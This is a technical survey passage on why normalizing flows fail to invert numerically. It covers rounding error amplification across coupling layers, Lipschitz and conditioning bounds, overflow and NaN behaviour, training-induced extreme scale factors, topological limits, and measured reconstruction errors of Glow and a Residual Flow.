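Behrmann and colleagues illustrate the exploding inverse with a layer whose scale factor is always 0.1 and whose shift is always 0.123456789. The input is (1, 1). Suppose the layer changes the second coordinate n times in a row:

1 → 0.22346 → 0.14580 → 0.13804 → 0.13726 → 0.13718 → …

Starting from 1, the values approach 0.13717421, which the layer leaves unchanged because 0.1 × 0.13717421 + 0.123456789 = 0.13717421. Each layer divides the distance from this number by ten, so the distance is about 0.863 × 10⁻ⁿ after n layers. Each inverse layer multiplies it by ten, so in exact arithmetic n inverse layers recover the starting value of 1.

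Rounding the output causes an error of up to half the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers, and the inverse multiplies it by ten at every layer:

| Format | Half a rounding step near 0.137 | Layers until the error reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 |
| float32 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.1 |
| float64 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 16.9 |

The input is 1, so at these depths the reconstruction error is as large as the input. Float64 takes twice the memory of float32 and delays the failure by about nine layers.

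The bfloat16 arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. In that format the scale factor becomes 0.10009766 and the shift 0.12353516, and both passes use these same numbers. Rounding after every operation gives:

| Layers | Result of the forward pass | Recovered value (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22363 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.14551 | 0.961 |
| 3 | 0.13770 | 0.570 |
| 4 | 0.13770 | 4.47 |
| 5 | 0.13770 | 43.5 |

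The output of the forward pass stops changing after three layers, so the inverse starts from the same number at any greater depth. Each additional layer then multiplies the error by about ten.

The Jacobian of n such layers, each with a scale factor of 0.1, is diagonal with singular values 1 and 10⁻ⁿ, so its condition number is 10ⁿ. With a scale factor of 1, the layer becomes additive and both singular values stay at 1. Twenty additive layers map an input of 1 to about 3.47. Running them forward and then inverting them in float32 takes forty additions and subtractions, whose rounding errors add up to less than 5 × 10⁻⁶. Behrmann and colleagues also plot small reconstruction errors for the additive version and exploding ones for the affine version.

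### What the forward pass has already lost

These failures begin in the forward pass, although the large numbers appear in the inverse. After four layers in bfloat16, the inputs 1 and 2 both give 0.13770, so no formula can tell them apart from the output alone.

There are 128 bfloat16 numbers from 0.5 up to but not including 1. A single layer of the example maps them to values between about 0.174 and 0.223, a range that contains only 52 bfloat16 numbers. Many inputs must therefore share an output after just one layer, even though the input 1 happens to survive it. Without the shift, the 128 numbers would land between 0.05 and 0.1, a range that also contains about 128 bfloat16 numbers because floating-point numbers lie closer together near zero.

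Each layer loses about 3.3 bits of precision (log₂ 10). Float32 resolves differences down to about 2⁻²⁷ near 0.137, and dividing 27 by 3.3 gives the eight layers in the table.

In *iVPF*, a paper on lossless compression with flows, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove that if the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant is below 1 at some point, rounding the outputs to the same evenly spaced grid as the inputs cannot give a one-to-one map when the grid is sufficiently fine. The flow shrinks the region around that point, so the region's image contains too few grid points to give each input its own output.

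Running only the inverse in float64 does not help, because a latent point stored in float32 has already lost the digits the inverse needs. Both passes need the higher precision, and even then a deep enough flow loses those digits. The problem persists in recent models. One variant in *Normalizing Flow Maps* is exactly invertible in theory but could lose invertibility numerically. Using float64 at inference and changing the training restored it.

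Sampling starts from random noise, so no digits have been lost in an earlier forward pass. In the example with n layers, drawing z₂ = 1 gives x₂ ≈ 0.863 × 10ⁿ. The rounding error grows by the same factor of 10ⁿ, so it stays small relative to the sample. The inverse can therefore compute this sample to nearly full relative precision, even though it can fail badly on a round trip.

### Lipschitz bounds for additive and affine layers

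Behrmann and colleagues express the round trip in one inequality. Let δ be the error in the computed latent point, and let δ₂ be the error that the computed inverse adds. Then

round-trip error ≤ Lip(F⁻¹) · ‖δ‖ + ‖δ₂‖

where Lip(F⁻¹) is the Lipschitz constant of the inverse. In the float32 example with eight layers, Lip(F⁻¹) is 10⁸ and δ is up to 7.5 × 10⁻⁹, so the first term is up to 0.75. The term δ₂ can be large too. It covers the whole inverse pass, so it includes rounding errors from early steps that later steps have stretched. Behrmann and colleagues concede that numerical values for δ and δ₂ are hard to obtain in a deep network, and they use the inequality mainly to show that Lip(F⁻¹) is the quantity to control.

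For an additive layer, the bound is short. Take a small displacement of the input with length 1. The layer copies the displacement and adds to its second half a change in the shift, which has a length of at most Lip(t), the Lipschitz constant of t. The result has a length of at most

1 + Lip(t)

The inverse only replaces the plus sign with a minus sign, so the same bound holds in both directions and at every point. Because the inverse stretches distances by at most a factor of L, the layer can shrink them by at most the same factor.

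An affine layer needs more quantities. Suppose all coordinates of the input to the forward or inverse map are at most R in size. Within that region, let G and H be the largest values of g and 1/g, let G′ and H′ be the largest sizes of their derivatives, and let T be the largest size of the shift. The bounds of Behrmann and colleagues are then:

| Layer | Forward bound | Inverse bound | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
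| Additive | 1 + Lip(t) | 1 + Lip(t) | everywhere |
| Affine | max(1, G) + R·G′·Lip(s) + Lip(t) | max(1, H) + (R + T)·H′·Lip(s) + H·Lip(t) | only up to size R |
| Actnorm | largest abs(u) | 1 / smallest abs(u) | everywhere |
| 1×1 convolution | largest singular value of W | 1 / smallest singular value of W | everywhere |

The terms in the inverse bound for the affine layer correspond to those in the error formula for one step. H accounts for division by a small scale factor, H·Lip(t) for the error in the shift after that division, and (R + T)·H′·Lip(s) for the effect of the wrong scale on y₂ − t.

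Suppose s and t both have Lipschitz constant 1, s stays between −3 and 3 with g = exp(s), and coordinates and shifts are at most 5 in absolute value. The bound on the inverse's Lipschitz constant is then 2 for the additive layer and about 241 for the affine layer.

### Theorem 2 and its proof

Behrmann and colleagues collect these results in their Theorem 2. It compares an additive and an affine layer with the same function t, and it assumes that s, t and g are continuously differentiable, Lipschitz and not constant. It makes two claims:

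- Affine layers have strictly larger bi-Lipschitz bounds than additive layers.
- Additive layers have bounds that hold for all inputs, while affine layers have only local bounds, which hold within a limited region.

The proof that affine layers have larger bounds relies on the additional positive terms in their formulas. This reasoning is correct for the forward direction, but it can fail for the inverse if all scale factors exceed 1, because the affine formula then multiplies Lip(t) by a number below 1. For example, if the scale factor is close to 2, s varies very little, and Lip(t) = 10, the inverse bound is about 6 for the affine layer and 11 for the additive layer. The formulas also give only upper bounds, so comparing them does not show that every affine layer stretches distances more than its additive counterpart.

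An affine coupling layer and its inverse have only local Lipschitz bounds, because their derivatives can be arbitrarily large. For example, the simplified layer F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · f(x₂) has derivative x₁ · f′(x₂) with respect to x₂, which grows without limit as x₁ grows, unless f is constant. The Jacobians of a full affine layer and of its inverse contain products of the same kind.

In the two-coordinate example, increasing x₂ from 2 to 2,000 raises the derivative of y₂ with respect to x₁ from 0.541 to 541, although the scale factor stays at 0.1353. For the inverse, the magnitude of the derivative of x₂ with respect to y₁ grows from 4 to 4,000.

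The repeated layer with scale factor 0.1 loses precision only through depth. Its scale is constant, so the theorem does not cover it, and each layer's inverse has a global Lipschitz constant of exactly 10. By contrast, a single affine layer with a varying scale can have an unstable inverse if its inputs are large enough. Restricting such a layer's scale factor to a safe range, such as 0.5 to 1, therefore limits how much the division amplifies errors but does not give the inverse a global Lipschitz bound.

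Additive layers can also amplify errors. If t(x₁) = 10 · x₁, the layer and its inverse each stretch some displacements by a factor of about 10.1, so several such layers can lose digits as fast as the 0.1 example. The advantage of additive layers is that limiting the steepness of t is enough to limit the layer's amplification for all inputs. Most flows in use impose no limit of either kind, and *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (2019) observes that their bi-Lipschitz constants are unconstrained.

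### What worst-case bounds leave out

Behrmann and colleagues say their bounds can guide design but are rarely useful as numbers, because the bound for a network is the product of its layers' bounds. In the comparison above, ten affine layers would have an inverse bound of 241¹⁰, or about 7 × 10²³. A flow that amplified errors by that much would be useless in any common floating-point format, but the bound is only an upper limit, so the actual amplification may be smaller.

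One reason for the gap is that layers can undo each other's stretching. Suppose one layer multiplies the second coordinate by 0.1, the next multiplies it by 10, and the pair repeats n times. The inverse of the first layer has Lipschitz constant 10. The inverse of the second has Lipschitz constant 1, because it leaves the first coordinate unchanged. The product of the bounds is 10ⁿ, but the whole chain is the identity map, which has Lipschitz constant 1. If the first layer also adds a shift, each pair loses a few digits to rounding, but later pairs do not amplify this error.

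The coupling layers in Glow's code can only shrink coordinates. How much precision such a model loses depends on how far it shrinks a coordinate before other layers expand it again, which a list of its scale factors does not show.

A bound also assumes that the error points in the direction the map stretches most. A random error in a 3,072-dimensional space has about 1/55 of its length along any one direction, but this factor of 55 delays the failure in the 0.1 example by less than two layers.

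The most important thing a Lipschitz constant leaves out is probably where the data lie. It describes the worst point in a region, and real data may stay away from that point. *FloDR* (2026), a method that uses a flow to draw two-dimensional maps of high-dimensional data, inverted its data almost perfectly. On four benchmark datasets in float32, the median relative round-trip error was between 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ and 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, which is less than ten rounding units. The worst point had an error of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. In float64 the errors stayed below 10⁻¹⁴. But the flow's inverse amplifies latent values that are unlike those of any training point.

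Rounding errors can grow exponentially in practice. Xu and Campbell compared flows computed in 64-bit arithmetic with the same flows in 2,048-bit arithmetic. In two test problems, the error reached the scale of the distribution within 100 steps, growing by an average factor of roughly 1.4 per step. The flows' samples and densities nevertheless stayed accurate, so even a correct estimate of the round-trip error is not enough to determine how much harm the error does.

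### A determinant of 1 does not protect the inverse

Large and small singular values can cancel in the determinant, and depth makes the problem worse. After four layers that each multiply the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 10, the condition number is 10⁸, while the log-determinant is still 0. The first coordinate loses digits just as in the 0.1 example, and expanding the second does not recover them.

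Zhang and colleagues use this kind of layer. They require the values of s in each affine layer to add up to 0, so the determinant is 1 for every input. Ordinary multiplication and division still fail to invert such a layer after rounding. They illustrate their method with integers and the scale factors 8/6, 6/11 and 11/8, which apply to different coordinates and have a product of 1. With rounding to the nearest integer, the factor 6/11 sends both 49 and 50 to 27, so the inverse cannot recover the original value from 27. The factor 8/6 sends 40 to 53 and 41 to 55, so no integer maps to 54.

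*Expressivity of Bi-Lipschitz Normalizing Flows* (Schönlieb and Iske, 2026) explains that if a map on n dimensions stretches every distance by a factor between c and C, its determinant lies between cⁿ and Cⁿ in size. However, a bounded determinant does not imply bounded stretching. The paper gives the example of coupling flows with bounded scales, whose determinant is bounded although the map need not be globally bi-Lipschitz. The autoregressive layer zᵢ = xᵢ − a · xᵢ₋₁ is a more extreme example. Its determinant is 1 and its forward direction stretches distances by at most 1 + a, but with a = 2 and 100 coordinates, its inverse enlarges an error in the first coordinate by a factor of 2⁹⁹ in the last.

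### Overflow, Inf and NaN

The errors described so far still produce finite numbers, but a scale factor can also fall outside the format's range. In *When Attention Goes Blind*, a study of a related failure in language models, Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) measured where this happens in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The table gives their limits for float32 and bfloat16, and the limits Blanchard and colleagues calculate for float64 and float16. Float16 is a 16-bit format with more significant bits than bfloat16 but a much smaller range.

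| Format | exp(s) is Inf above | exp(s) is 0 below | 1 · exp(s) + 1 rounds to 1 below |
|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 710 | −744 | −36.7 |
| float32 | 88.7 | −103 | −16.6 |
| bfloat16 | 88.7 | −92 | −5.5 |
| float16 | 11.0 | −16.6 | −7.6 |

The last column shows when a scaled input of 1 is lost to rounding as a shift of 1 is added. In every format, this happens well before the exponential reaches 0. In bfloat16, a network output of −6 is enough to make the forward pass return only the shift, so the inverse computes (1 − 1) / exp(−6) = 0 instead of 1. All the values are finite, so checking for Inf and NaN doesn't detect the error.

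In float32, exp(s) overflows to Inf when s is above 88.7. The forward pass then multiplies x₂ by Inf and gets Inf, or NaN if x₂ is 0. Sampling divides a finite number by Inf and gets 0, whatever the noise was. When s is below −103.3, exp(s) underflows to 0, so the forward pass outputs only the shift. Inverting this output divides 0 by 0, which gives NaN. During sampling, y₂ usually differs from the shift because it comes from random noise, so the division gives Inf.

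None of this shows up in the log-determinant when g is the exponential, because the log-determinant sums the values of s without exponentiating them. A layer that has erased a coordinate with s = −104 still contributes −104 to the log-likelihood for that coordinate.

Near the limits of float32, dividing by exp(s) and multiplying by exp(−s) can give different results. At s = −95, exp(s) is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁴², which float32 can still hold with reduced precision. Dividing 0 by this number gives 0, but multiplying 0 by exp(−s) gives NaN because exp(−s) overflows to Inf. TarFlow's inverse uses multiplication, so it can overflow while the forward factor is still above 0.

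Inverting the flow can also produce Inf when no single scale factor is extreme. In the example with scale factor 0.1, a latent value of 1 grows tenfold with each inverted layer and exceeds the largest float32 number after 39 layers.

An Inf in one coordinate usually spreads to others as NaN. The next layer feeds it into a network that multiplies it by positive and negative weights and adds the results, and Inf − Inf is NaN. Masks can produce NaN even sooner. Real NVP masks the values to be changed by multiplying them by 0, so if one of them is Inf, a program that follows the formula literally computes 0 × Inf, which is NaN. The network then returns NaN for the scale and shift of every coordinate that depends on that input. In a convolutional network these are the neighbouring pixels, and the affected region grows with each further layer that the program inverts.

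## Why training produces extreme scale factors

Maximum-likelihood training never runs the inverse, yet its loss helps to keep the inverse stable near the training data. Behrmann and colleagues explain this by writing the log-determinant as a sum over the singular values r₁, …, r_d of the Jacobian of F. For a data point x, the loss is then, up to a constant,

½‖F(x)‖² − Σᵢ log rᵢ(x)

This protection ends where the training data end, and some datasets drive the scale factors to extremes even where it applies.

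### What the loss does to singular values

Very small singular values of F make the inverse unstable, and the log-determinant term counteracts them. Raising a singular value from 0.001 to 0.002 lowers the loss by 0.69, while raising one from 1 to 1.001 lowers it by only 0.001. The Gaussian term keeps the forward direction stable by discouraging large singular values, since it penalizes the large latent points they usually produce.

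The log-determinant penalizes small scale factors only weakly when the scale factor is an exponential, g = exp(s). The penalty is linear in s, so lowering s from 0 to −10 adds only 10 nats to the loss, although the inverse now multiplies by about 22,000. For a 32 × 32 colour image, this is 0.005 bits per dimension, far less than the difference between Real NVP and Glow. A slightly better fit elsewhere in the image can outweigh this penalty.

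Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows*, give a formula for the single affine layer that lowers the loss the most. Let m(x₁) and w(x₁) be the mean and standard deviation of a changed coordinate x₂ among data points with the same kept half x₁. The best layer subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation:

y₂ = (x₂ − m(x₁)) / w(x₁)

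The best scale factor for a coupling layer is 1/w(x₁), where w(x₁) is the standard deviation of x₂ given x₁. The best factor is therefore about 1,000 if x₁ predicts x₂ to within about 0.001, and 0.001 if x₂ still varies with a standard deviation of 1,000 once x₁ is known.

In a deep flow, w describes values that earlier layers have transformed, so scaling the input images to a moderate range does not bound w. The Gaussian term limits only the final latent point. Behrmann and colleagues point out that one part of a flow can produce very large values that the next part cancels, and suggest limiting the size of intermediate values where a flow needs more stability.

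Neither term of the loss constrains the scale factor away from the training data. Suppose a network learns s(x₁) = −2x₁ from data with x₁ between −1 and 1. The scale factor stays between 0.14 and 7.4 on the data. At x₁ = 10 the same formula gives a scale factor of 2 × 10⁻⁹, and no training example would have corrected it. Behrmann and colleagues saw this pattern in affine flows trained on a two-dimensional checkerboard, which became non-invertible outside the board. Within the board, reconstruction errors were larger along the edges of the squares, where the density jumps.

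### Data on isolated points or thin surfaces

For some datasets the loss has no minimum at all. Take one affine layer with a kept coordinate x₁, a changed coordinate x₂, scale factor g and shift t. Its loss at one data point is

½x₁² + ½(g·x₂ + t)² − log g

If t = −g·x₂, the middle term vanishes and the loss is ½x₁² − log g, which falls without limit as g grows. With g = 10⁶, the log-likelihood is 13.8 higher than with g = 1, and each further tenfold increase in g adds 2.3.

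The layer computes t from x₁ alone, so it can produce t = −g·x₂ only if x₁ determines x₂. This is true when the data lie on a curve x₂ = h(x₁), and the network can then learn the shift −g·h(x₁). It is also true of any finite training set in which no two points share the same x₁. If the network is large enough to memorize those points, the likelihood of the training set grows without bound, as it does with spikes on integer pixel values.

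*On the Robustness of Normalizing Flows for Inverse Problems in Imaging* (Hong, Park and Chun, 2022) derives the same result for a conditional layer, whose scale and shift depend on a second input, such as a blurred photograph for the flow to sharpen. It cites an earlier finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that scale factors in affine layers often diverge to infinity and worsen density estimates.

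Real data usually have some thickness. If x₂ scatters around the curve with standard deviation w, the middle term averages ½g²w² and the loss is lowest at g = 1/w, which agrees with the formula of Draxler and colleagues. The likelihood is then bounded, but the optimal scale factor is still a million when w = 10⁻⁶. Adding noise to the data puts a lower limit on w.

Large scale factors make the forward direction unstable. The layer multiplies any error in x₂ by g and computes y₂ as a small difference between two large numbers, g·x₂ and g·h(x₁). For g = 10⁶ and x₂ = 1, both products are near a million, where neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so the latent coordinate can easily be off by 0.03. The inverse divides this error by a million and recovers x₂ almost perfectly. A round-trip test would therefore miss the instability, even though small changes in the input move the latent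 point a long way.

Many designers prevent the divergence by capping the scale factor g, but the inverse can then become unstable instead. SRFlow, which sharpens images, and LLFlow, which brightens dark photographs, both limit g to at most 1. Hong and colleagues show that the loss of their one-layer model then has a minimum at g = 1, with the shift equal to minus the changed coordinate. Since the best value is also the largest allowed, any error in g makes it too small. On familiar inputs g stays close to 1, but on an unfamiliar condition it can fall far below 1, and sampling then divides by this small number.

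Hong and colleagues derive the optimum on the training data but rely on experiments, rather than a proof, for the claim that g becomes small elsewhere. In a two-dimensional test, they shifted the condition away from the training range and tracked the variance of the values from layer to layer during sampling. At one affine layer, the variance grew more than 10,000-fold, which corresponds to stretching by a factor of more than 100. For conditions within the training range, the variance hardly changed at that layer.

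Images are probably close to the thin case. Koehler, Mehta and Risteski (2020) argue in *Representational aspects of depth and conditioning in normalizing flows* that natural images have a low-dimensional structure, so a good noise-to-data map may have to be nearly singular, flattening the noise almost completely in some directions. Draxler extends the point to sound and sensor readings in *Architectural Constraints of Normalizing Flows*. Compression programs can describe such data with far fewer numbers than the raw format uses, but a flow also has to model the negligible variation in the remaining dimensions.

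### Two separated clusters

Clusters with little data between them make the inverse steep. Consider one-dimensional data drawn with equal probability from two Gaussians centred at −a and a, each with standard deviation σ. An increasing map from noise to data must preserve probability, so its slope at any point is the density of the noise divided by the density of the data:

dx/dz = p_Z(z) / p_X(x)

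By symmetry, the map sends z = 0 to x = 0. The noise density there is 1/√(2π). The data density halfway between the clusters is exp(−a²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)), because each Gaussian contributes half of this amount. The slope is therefore

σ · exp(a²/2σ²)

For a = 3 and σ = 0.5, the exponent is 18 and the slope is about 3.3 × 10⁷. In one dimension the only other smooth map that fits is the mirror image, which is equally steep, so no choice of architecture avoids this slope if the model is to match the density exactly. Narrower clusters make it grow very quickly:

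| σ, with clusters at ±3 | Slope of the noise-to-data map at zero | Log-determinant of F at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | −4.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 × 10⁷ | −17.3 |
| 0.25 | 4.6 × 10³⁰ | −70.6 |

The last column shows the total log-determinant the layers must produce. If ten layers share a log-determinant of −17.3 equally, each needs a scale factor of about 0.18 between the clusters.

For σ = 0.5, the steep region spans only the latent points between −0.00004 and 0.00004, which map to all data values from −1 to 1. About one sample in 32,000 lands there. In this region, moving z from 0 to 6 × 10⁻⁸, a typical float32 rounding error for numbers near 1, moves x from 0 to 0.33. The slope is only 0.8 at the centre of either cluster, so a round trip accurately recovers ordinary data points but not points in the gap between the clusters.

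Additive layers cannot create such a gap. Draxler and colleagues prove that a flow with a constant determinant has as many density peaks as its noise distribution. With Gaussian noise it has one peak, so a bridge of relatively high density always connects the two clusters. An affine flow can empty the gap because its scale factors can be small there and moderate elsewhere. The small factors improve the fit but also make the inverse steep.

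However, the loss improves very little once the slope is large. In the example with σ = 0.5, limiting the slope to 1,000 forces the model to put slightly too much probability between the clusters, but this lowers the average log-likelihood by less than 0.001. Raising the slope by the remaining factor of about 30,000 gains almost nothing, so a trained flow may stop well short of the exact slope and leave a faint bridge between the clusters.

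This estimate extends to any number of dimensions through the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which describes how quickly a region of Gaussian noise gains probability as it expands. If the noise-to-data map stretches distances by at most a factor of L, and two clusters of nearly equal weight are a distance D apart, with D/L small, then at least about 0.4 · D/L of the probability must fall between them. Halving this minimum requires doubling L.

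### The topological theorem

*Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* proves a general version of this conflict. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region that contains its probability. Two regions are homeomorphic if a continuous one-to-one map with a continuous inverse takes one onto the other. Such maps preserve the number of separate pieces and holes. A filled disc is homeomorphic to a filled square, but not to a ring or two separate discs.

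The theorem uses the bi-Lipschitz constant, the smallest number M such that neither the map nor its inverse stretches any distance by more than a factor of M. If the supports of the noise and the data are not homeomorphic, M goes to infinity along any sequence of maps whose output distributions converge to the data distribution.

Suppose M stayed below a fixed bound as the fit became arbitrarily good. A subsequence of the maps would then converge to a limit map with the same bound. This map would be continuous in both directions and carry the noise exactly onto the data. The two supports would therefore be homeomorphic, which contradicts the assumption that they are not.

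The theorem applies to practically every training objective, because convergence in the usual measures of fit, such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the Wasserstein distance, implies the kind of convergence it requires. The KL divergence is how much lower the average log-likelihood is under the model than under the true distribution, so maximum-likelihood training minimizes it. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

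Because M covers both directions, the theorem does not specify which one becomes unstable. The forward direction does for data on a curve in the plane, because it has to spread a thin line over a two-dimensional Gaussian, and the inverse does for separated clusters, because it has to split connected noise.

The theorem does not strictly apply to two Gaussian clusters, because their density is positive everywhere, just like that of the noise. A corollary covers targets like this, which lie within a small distance ε of a distribution whose support has the wrong topology. If a model fits such a target to within ε, its bi-Lipschitz constant must be at least M(ε), which grows to infinity as ε shrinks to zero. The corollary gives no formula for M(ε), so it does not establish whether a particular image model needs a constant of 100 or of 10¹⁰.

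The paper concludes that requiring more numerical stability from a flow reduces the set of distributions it can approximate arbitrarily well. Recent overviews still accept this conclusion. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) repeats that disconnected data or data with a hole force the Lipschitz constant in one direction to blow up. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) lists steep maps between separated modes as a limitation of flows.

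### Must expressive coupling flows be badly conditioned?

The topological theorem concerns difficult data, so it leaves open whether coupling layers, which can change only half of the coordinates at a time, are badly conditioned even on easy data. Koehler and colleagues proved that three affine layers can approximate a very wide range of distributions, but their construction is badly conditioned. *Universal Approximation for Log-concave Distributions using Well-conditioned Normalizing Flows* (Lee, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2021) gave a better-conditioned construction, as did later work by Draxler and colleagues. Schönlieb and Iske studied what bi-Lipschitz maps can achieve in general, without restricting them to coupling layers. In the table, ε is the allowed error.

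| Result | Data distributions | Measure of fit | Conditioning | Number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koehler and colleagues | bounded support, with a density, even dimension | Wasserstein distance | condition number grows at least like 1/ε | 3 |
| Lee and colleagues | log-concave, with added Gaussian coordinates | Wasserstein distance | bounded for all ε | no stated bound |
| Draxler and colleagues | continuous density, positive everywhere, finite mean and variance | improvement from one more block | bounded for each block | no bound |
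| Schönlieb and Iske | any density | total absolute difference between densities | finite, but may grow as ε shrinks | not a coupling flow |

The three layers of Koehler and colleagues rely on a trick that fails in floating-point arithmetic. An affine layer has no spare room to store intermediate results, so the construction hides information in the low-order digits of the other half of the variables (Mehta and Risteski, 2021). With a scale factor of 10⁻⁶ and a shift near 1, float32 keeps about one digit of the hidden value.

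Draxler and colleagues found another weakness in this construction, which is that all its scale factors are constants. The determinant is therefore the same everywhere, and they proved that flows of this kind cannot approximate every distribution in KL divergence. The construction succeeds only because the Wasserstein distance is less sensitive to errors in the density. Koehler and colleagues themselves had warned that the best model in Wasserstein distance can be very different from the best in KL divergence. The existence of a three-layer flow that fits in Wasserstein distance is therefore little evidence of what maximum-likelihood training would find.

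Part of the bad conditioning comes from using so few layers. Koehler and colleagues show that four alternating affine layers cannot exactly represent some well-conditioned linear maps. A shallow flow can approximate such maps arbitrarily well only if its condition number or second derivatives grow without bound. But 24 pairs of layers are enough to represent any invertible linear map with a positive determinant exactly, and therefore to fit any nondegenerate Gaussian.

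Distributions with clusters can require even more layers. In high dimensions, Koehler and colleagues construct distributions close to a mixture of k Gaussians. A flow with limited Lipschitz constants and p parameters per layer cannot approximate these distributions if it has at most k/p layers. The proof shows that the centres of the Gaussians can be arranged in far more ways than there are essentially different flows of that size, so no such flow can approximate the distribution for at least one arrangement. An ordinary generator, which need not be invertible, produces the same distribution with a fixed number of layers and a number of parameters proportional to k.

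Extra coordinates can improve the conditioning. Mehta and Risteski describe experiments in which each point of a two-dimensional dataset was padded with additional numbers. Padding with zeros gave very badly conditioned models and poor samples, as expected, because it places the data on a lower-dimensional surface. Padding with independent Gaussian noise often gave better conditioning and sharper samples than no padding.

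Lee and colleagues developed a theory to explain this observation. They assume that the data are log-concave, meaning that the log density curves downwards everywhere, with curvature between 1 and a number κ in every direction. For a Gaussian, this means standard deviations between 1/√κ and 1. They also pad the d data coordinates with d independent Gaussian ones. An affine flow can then approximate the padded distribution on a bounded region to any accuracy, with a condition number of at most a fixed power of κ.

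The proof treats the data coordinates as positions and the padding coordinates as velocities. It starts from underdamped Langevin dynamics, a random motion with friction that gradually turns the padded data into a Gaussian. It then shows that an equivalent deterministic motion is well conditioned, divides that motion into short time steps, and approximates each step with affine coupling layers.

The theorem's guarantee of good conditioning is weak. For κ = 10 and a friction of 1.5, the bound on the condition number of the underlying motion is 65,536, while a linear rescaling of a Gaussian with that range of curvatures needs a condition number of only √10, or about 3.2. More importantly, the assumptions exclude the difficult data. A log-concave density has a single peak, and κ limits how thin it can be. The theorem proves that affine layers, at least with padding, do not spoil the conditioning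 on this easier data, but it does not cover clustered data.

Draxler and colleagues allow clusters, as long as the density is positive everywhere. Their construction adds one block at a time. Each block rotates the data and applies the affine layer that lowers the KL divergence the most, subject to a bi-Lipschitz constant of at most L. Since the divergence cannot fall below zero, the improvements shrink towards zero. They prove that only a standard Gaussian cannot be improved by another such block, and they define convergence of the latent distribution in this sense.

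The limit L applies to each block separately, so 200 blocks with L = 1.1 can together reach a constant of about 1.9 × 10⁸. The result is therefore compatible with the topological theorem and does not guarantee an accurate inverse for the whole flow. It also does not prove convergence in KL divergence. Draxler and colleagues only conjecture that convergence, although the divergence fell in their experiment.

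Schönlieb and Iske proved in 2026 that, for any density, bi-Lipschitz maps can produce distributions arbitrarily close to it. They obtain these maps from diffusion models, by following the deterministic motion that connects the data with nearly Gaussian noise. Limits on expressivity therefore come from fixing one Lipschitz bound in advance for all accuracies, not from the bi-Lipschitz property itself. The proof shows that suitable maps exist, but not that a coupling flow can learn them.

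A finite bi-Lipschitz constant can still be far too large for floating-point arithmetic. For the two clusters at ±3 with σ = 0.5, the exact map has a constant of 3.3 × 10⁷, about twice the reciprocal of float32's unit roundoff (2⁻²⁴).

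## Inversion failures measured in trained flows

Whether a trained flow inverts correctly depends heavily on the input. Behrmann and colleagues found that one Glow model recovered all the CIFAR-10 photographs they tried and none of the noise images. Each of the usual tests can also miss failures that another detects.

### Five ways to test an inverse

The simplest test maps data through the flow and back, then compares the result with the original. It detects an exploding inverse only near the chosen inputs and does not detect an unstable forward direction.

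A round trip from noise starts with a Gaussian draw z, computes the sample x, and maps x back to a latent point. The forward map shrinks errors in x wherever the inverse has stretched them. For example, in a single float32 affine layer with a scale factor of 0.001 and a shift of 1, a round trip from x = 1 can be off by 6 × 10⁻⁵, while a round trip from z = 0.5 goes through x = −500 and recovers z to within about 10⁻⁷. With a scale factor of 1,000 and a shift of −1,000, the round trip from data is accurate to about 10⁻⁷ for x near 1, but the round trip from noise can be off by about 10⁻⁴.

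Samples can therefore be inaccurate even when the latent error is small. Behrmann and colleagues also reconstruct the samples themselves, using the round trip from data but starting with a generated image.

The singular values of a flow's Jacobian measure how strongly the flow would amplify an error in the forward or inverse direction. Behrmann and colleagues compute them by assembling the full Jacobian and running a standard singular value decomposition. For a CIFAR-10 image the matrix has 9.4 million entries, so the test suits small numbers of images. Its results hold only near the point tested. Rounding in the decomposition also gives every singular value an error of roughly the rounding unit times the largest singular value. In float32, a singular value 10⁸ times smaller than the largest is therefore indistinguishable from zero.

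Repeating a computation in higher precision measures the error of one direction alone, whereas forward and inverse errors can cancel in a round trip. Xu and Campbell compared 64-bit and 2,048-bit arithmetic separately for each direction, from 100 random starting points. Errors grew exponentially in two synthetic problems and two Bayesian regression problems with real data. Their flows repeat one map many times instead of stacking learned coupling layers, so the growth rates do not carry over to Glow.

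The high precision is necessary because the synthetic problems lost about half a bit of accuracy per step to error growth. At that rate, 64-bit arithmetic loses all 53 of its significant bits after about 110 steps, while 2,048 bits last for more than 4,000. Neural-network libraries usually support nothing more precise than float64, which is a valid reference only while its own errors remain small.

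All these tests use inputs that someone chose or drew at random. A search for the worst input instead starts from an ordinary one and changes it step by step to increase the round-trip error. The search can miss inputs where the inverse fails, and the failures it does find may be very rare in ordinary use.

### Glow and a Residual Flow on unfamiliar images

Behrmann and colleagues ran inputs through two publicly available models trained on CIFAR-10 and back again. The models were a Glow with 1×1 convolutions and a Residual Flow. Each Residual Flow layer has the form x + h(x), where h is a network with a Lipschitz constant below 1. This limit guarantees that the layer has an inverse, but the inverse has no formula and must be approximated iteratively.

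Besides CIFAR-10, the tests used 10,000 images from each of seven other collections, with pixel values scaled to the range used to train each model. Four collections contain real images of house numbers (SVHN), textures, scenes (Places) and many kinds of object (tinyImageNet). The other three consist of random noise, including Rademacher noise, in which each value is one of two extremes with equal probability.

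| Images | Glow, infinite reconstructions | Glow, mean error of the rest | Residual Flow, mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻² |
| SVHN | 0% | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.3 × 10⁻² |
| Places | 24.9% | 9.9 × 10⁻² | 2.9 × 10⁻² |
| Textures | 37.0% | 7.8 × 10⁻² | 2.0 × 10⁻² |
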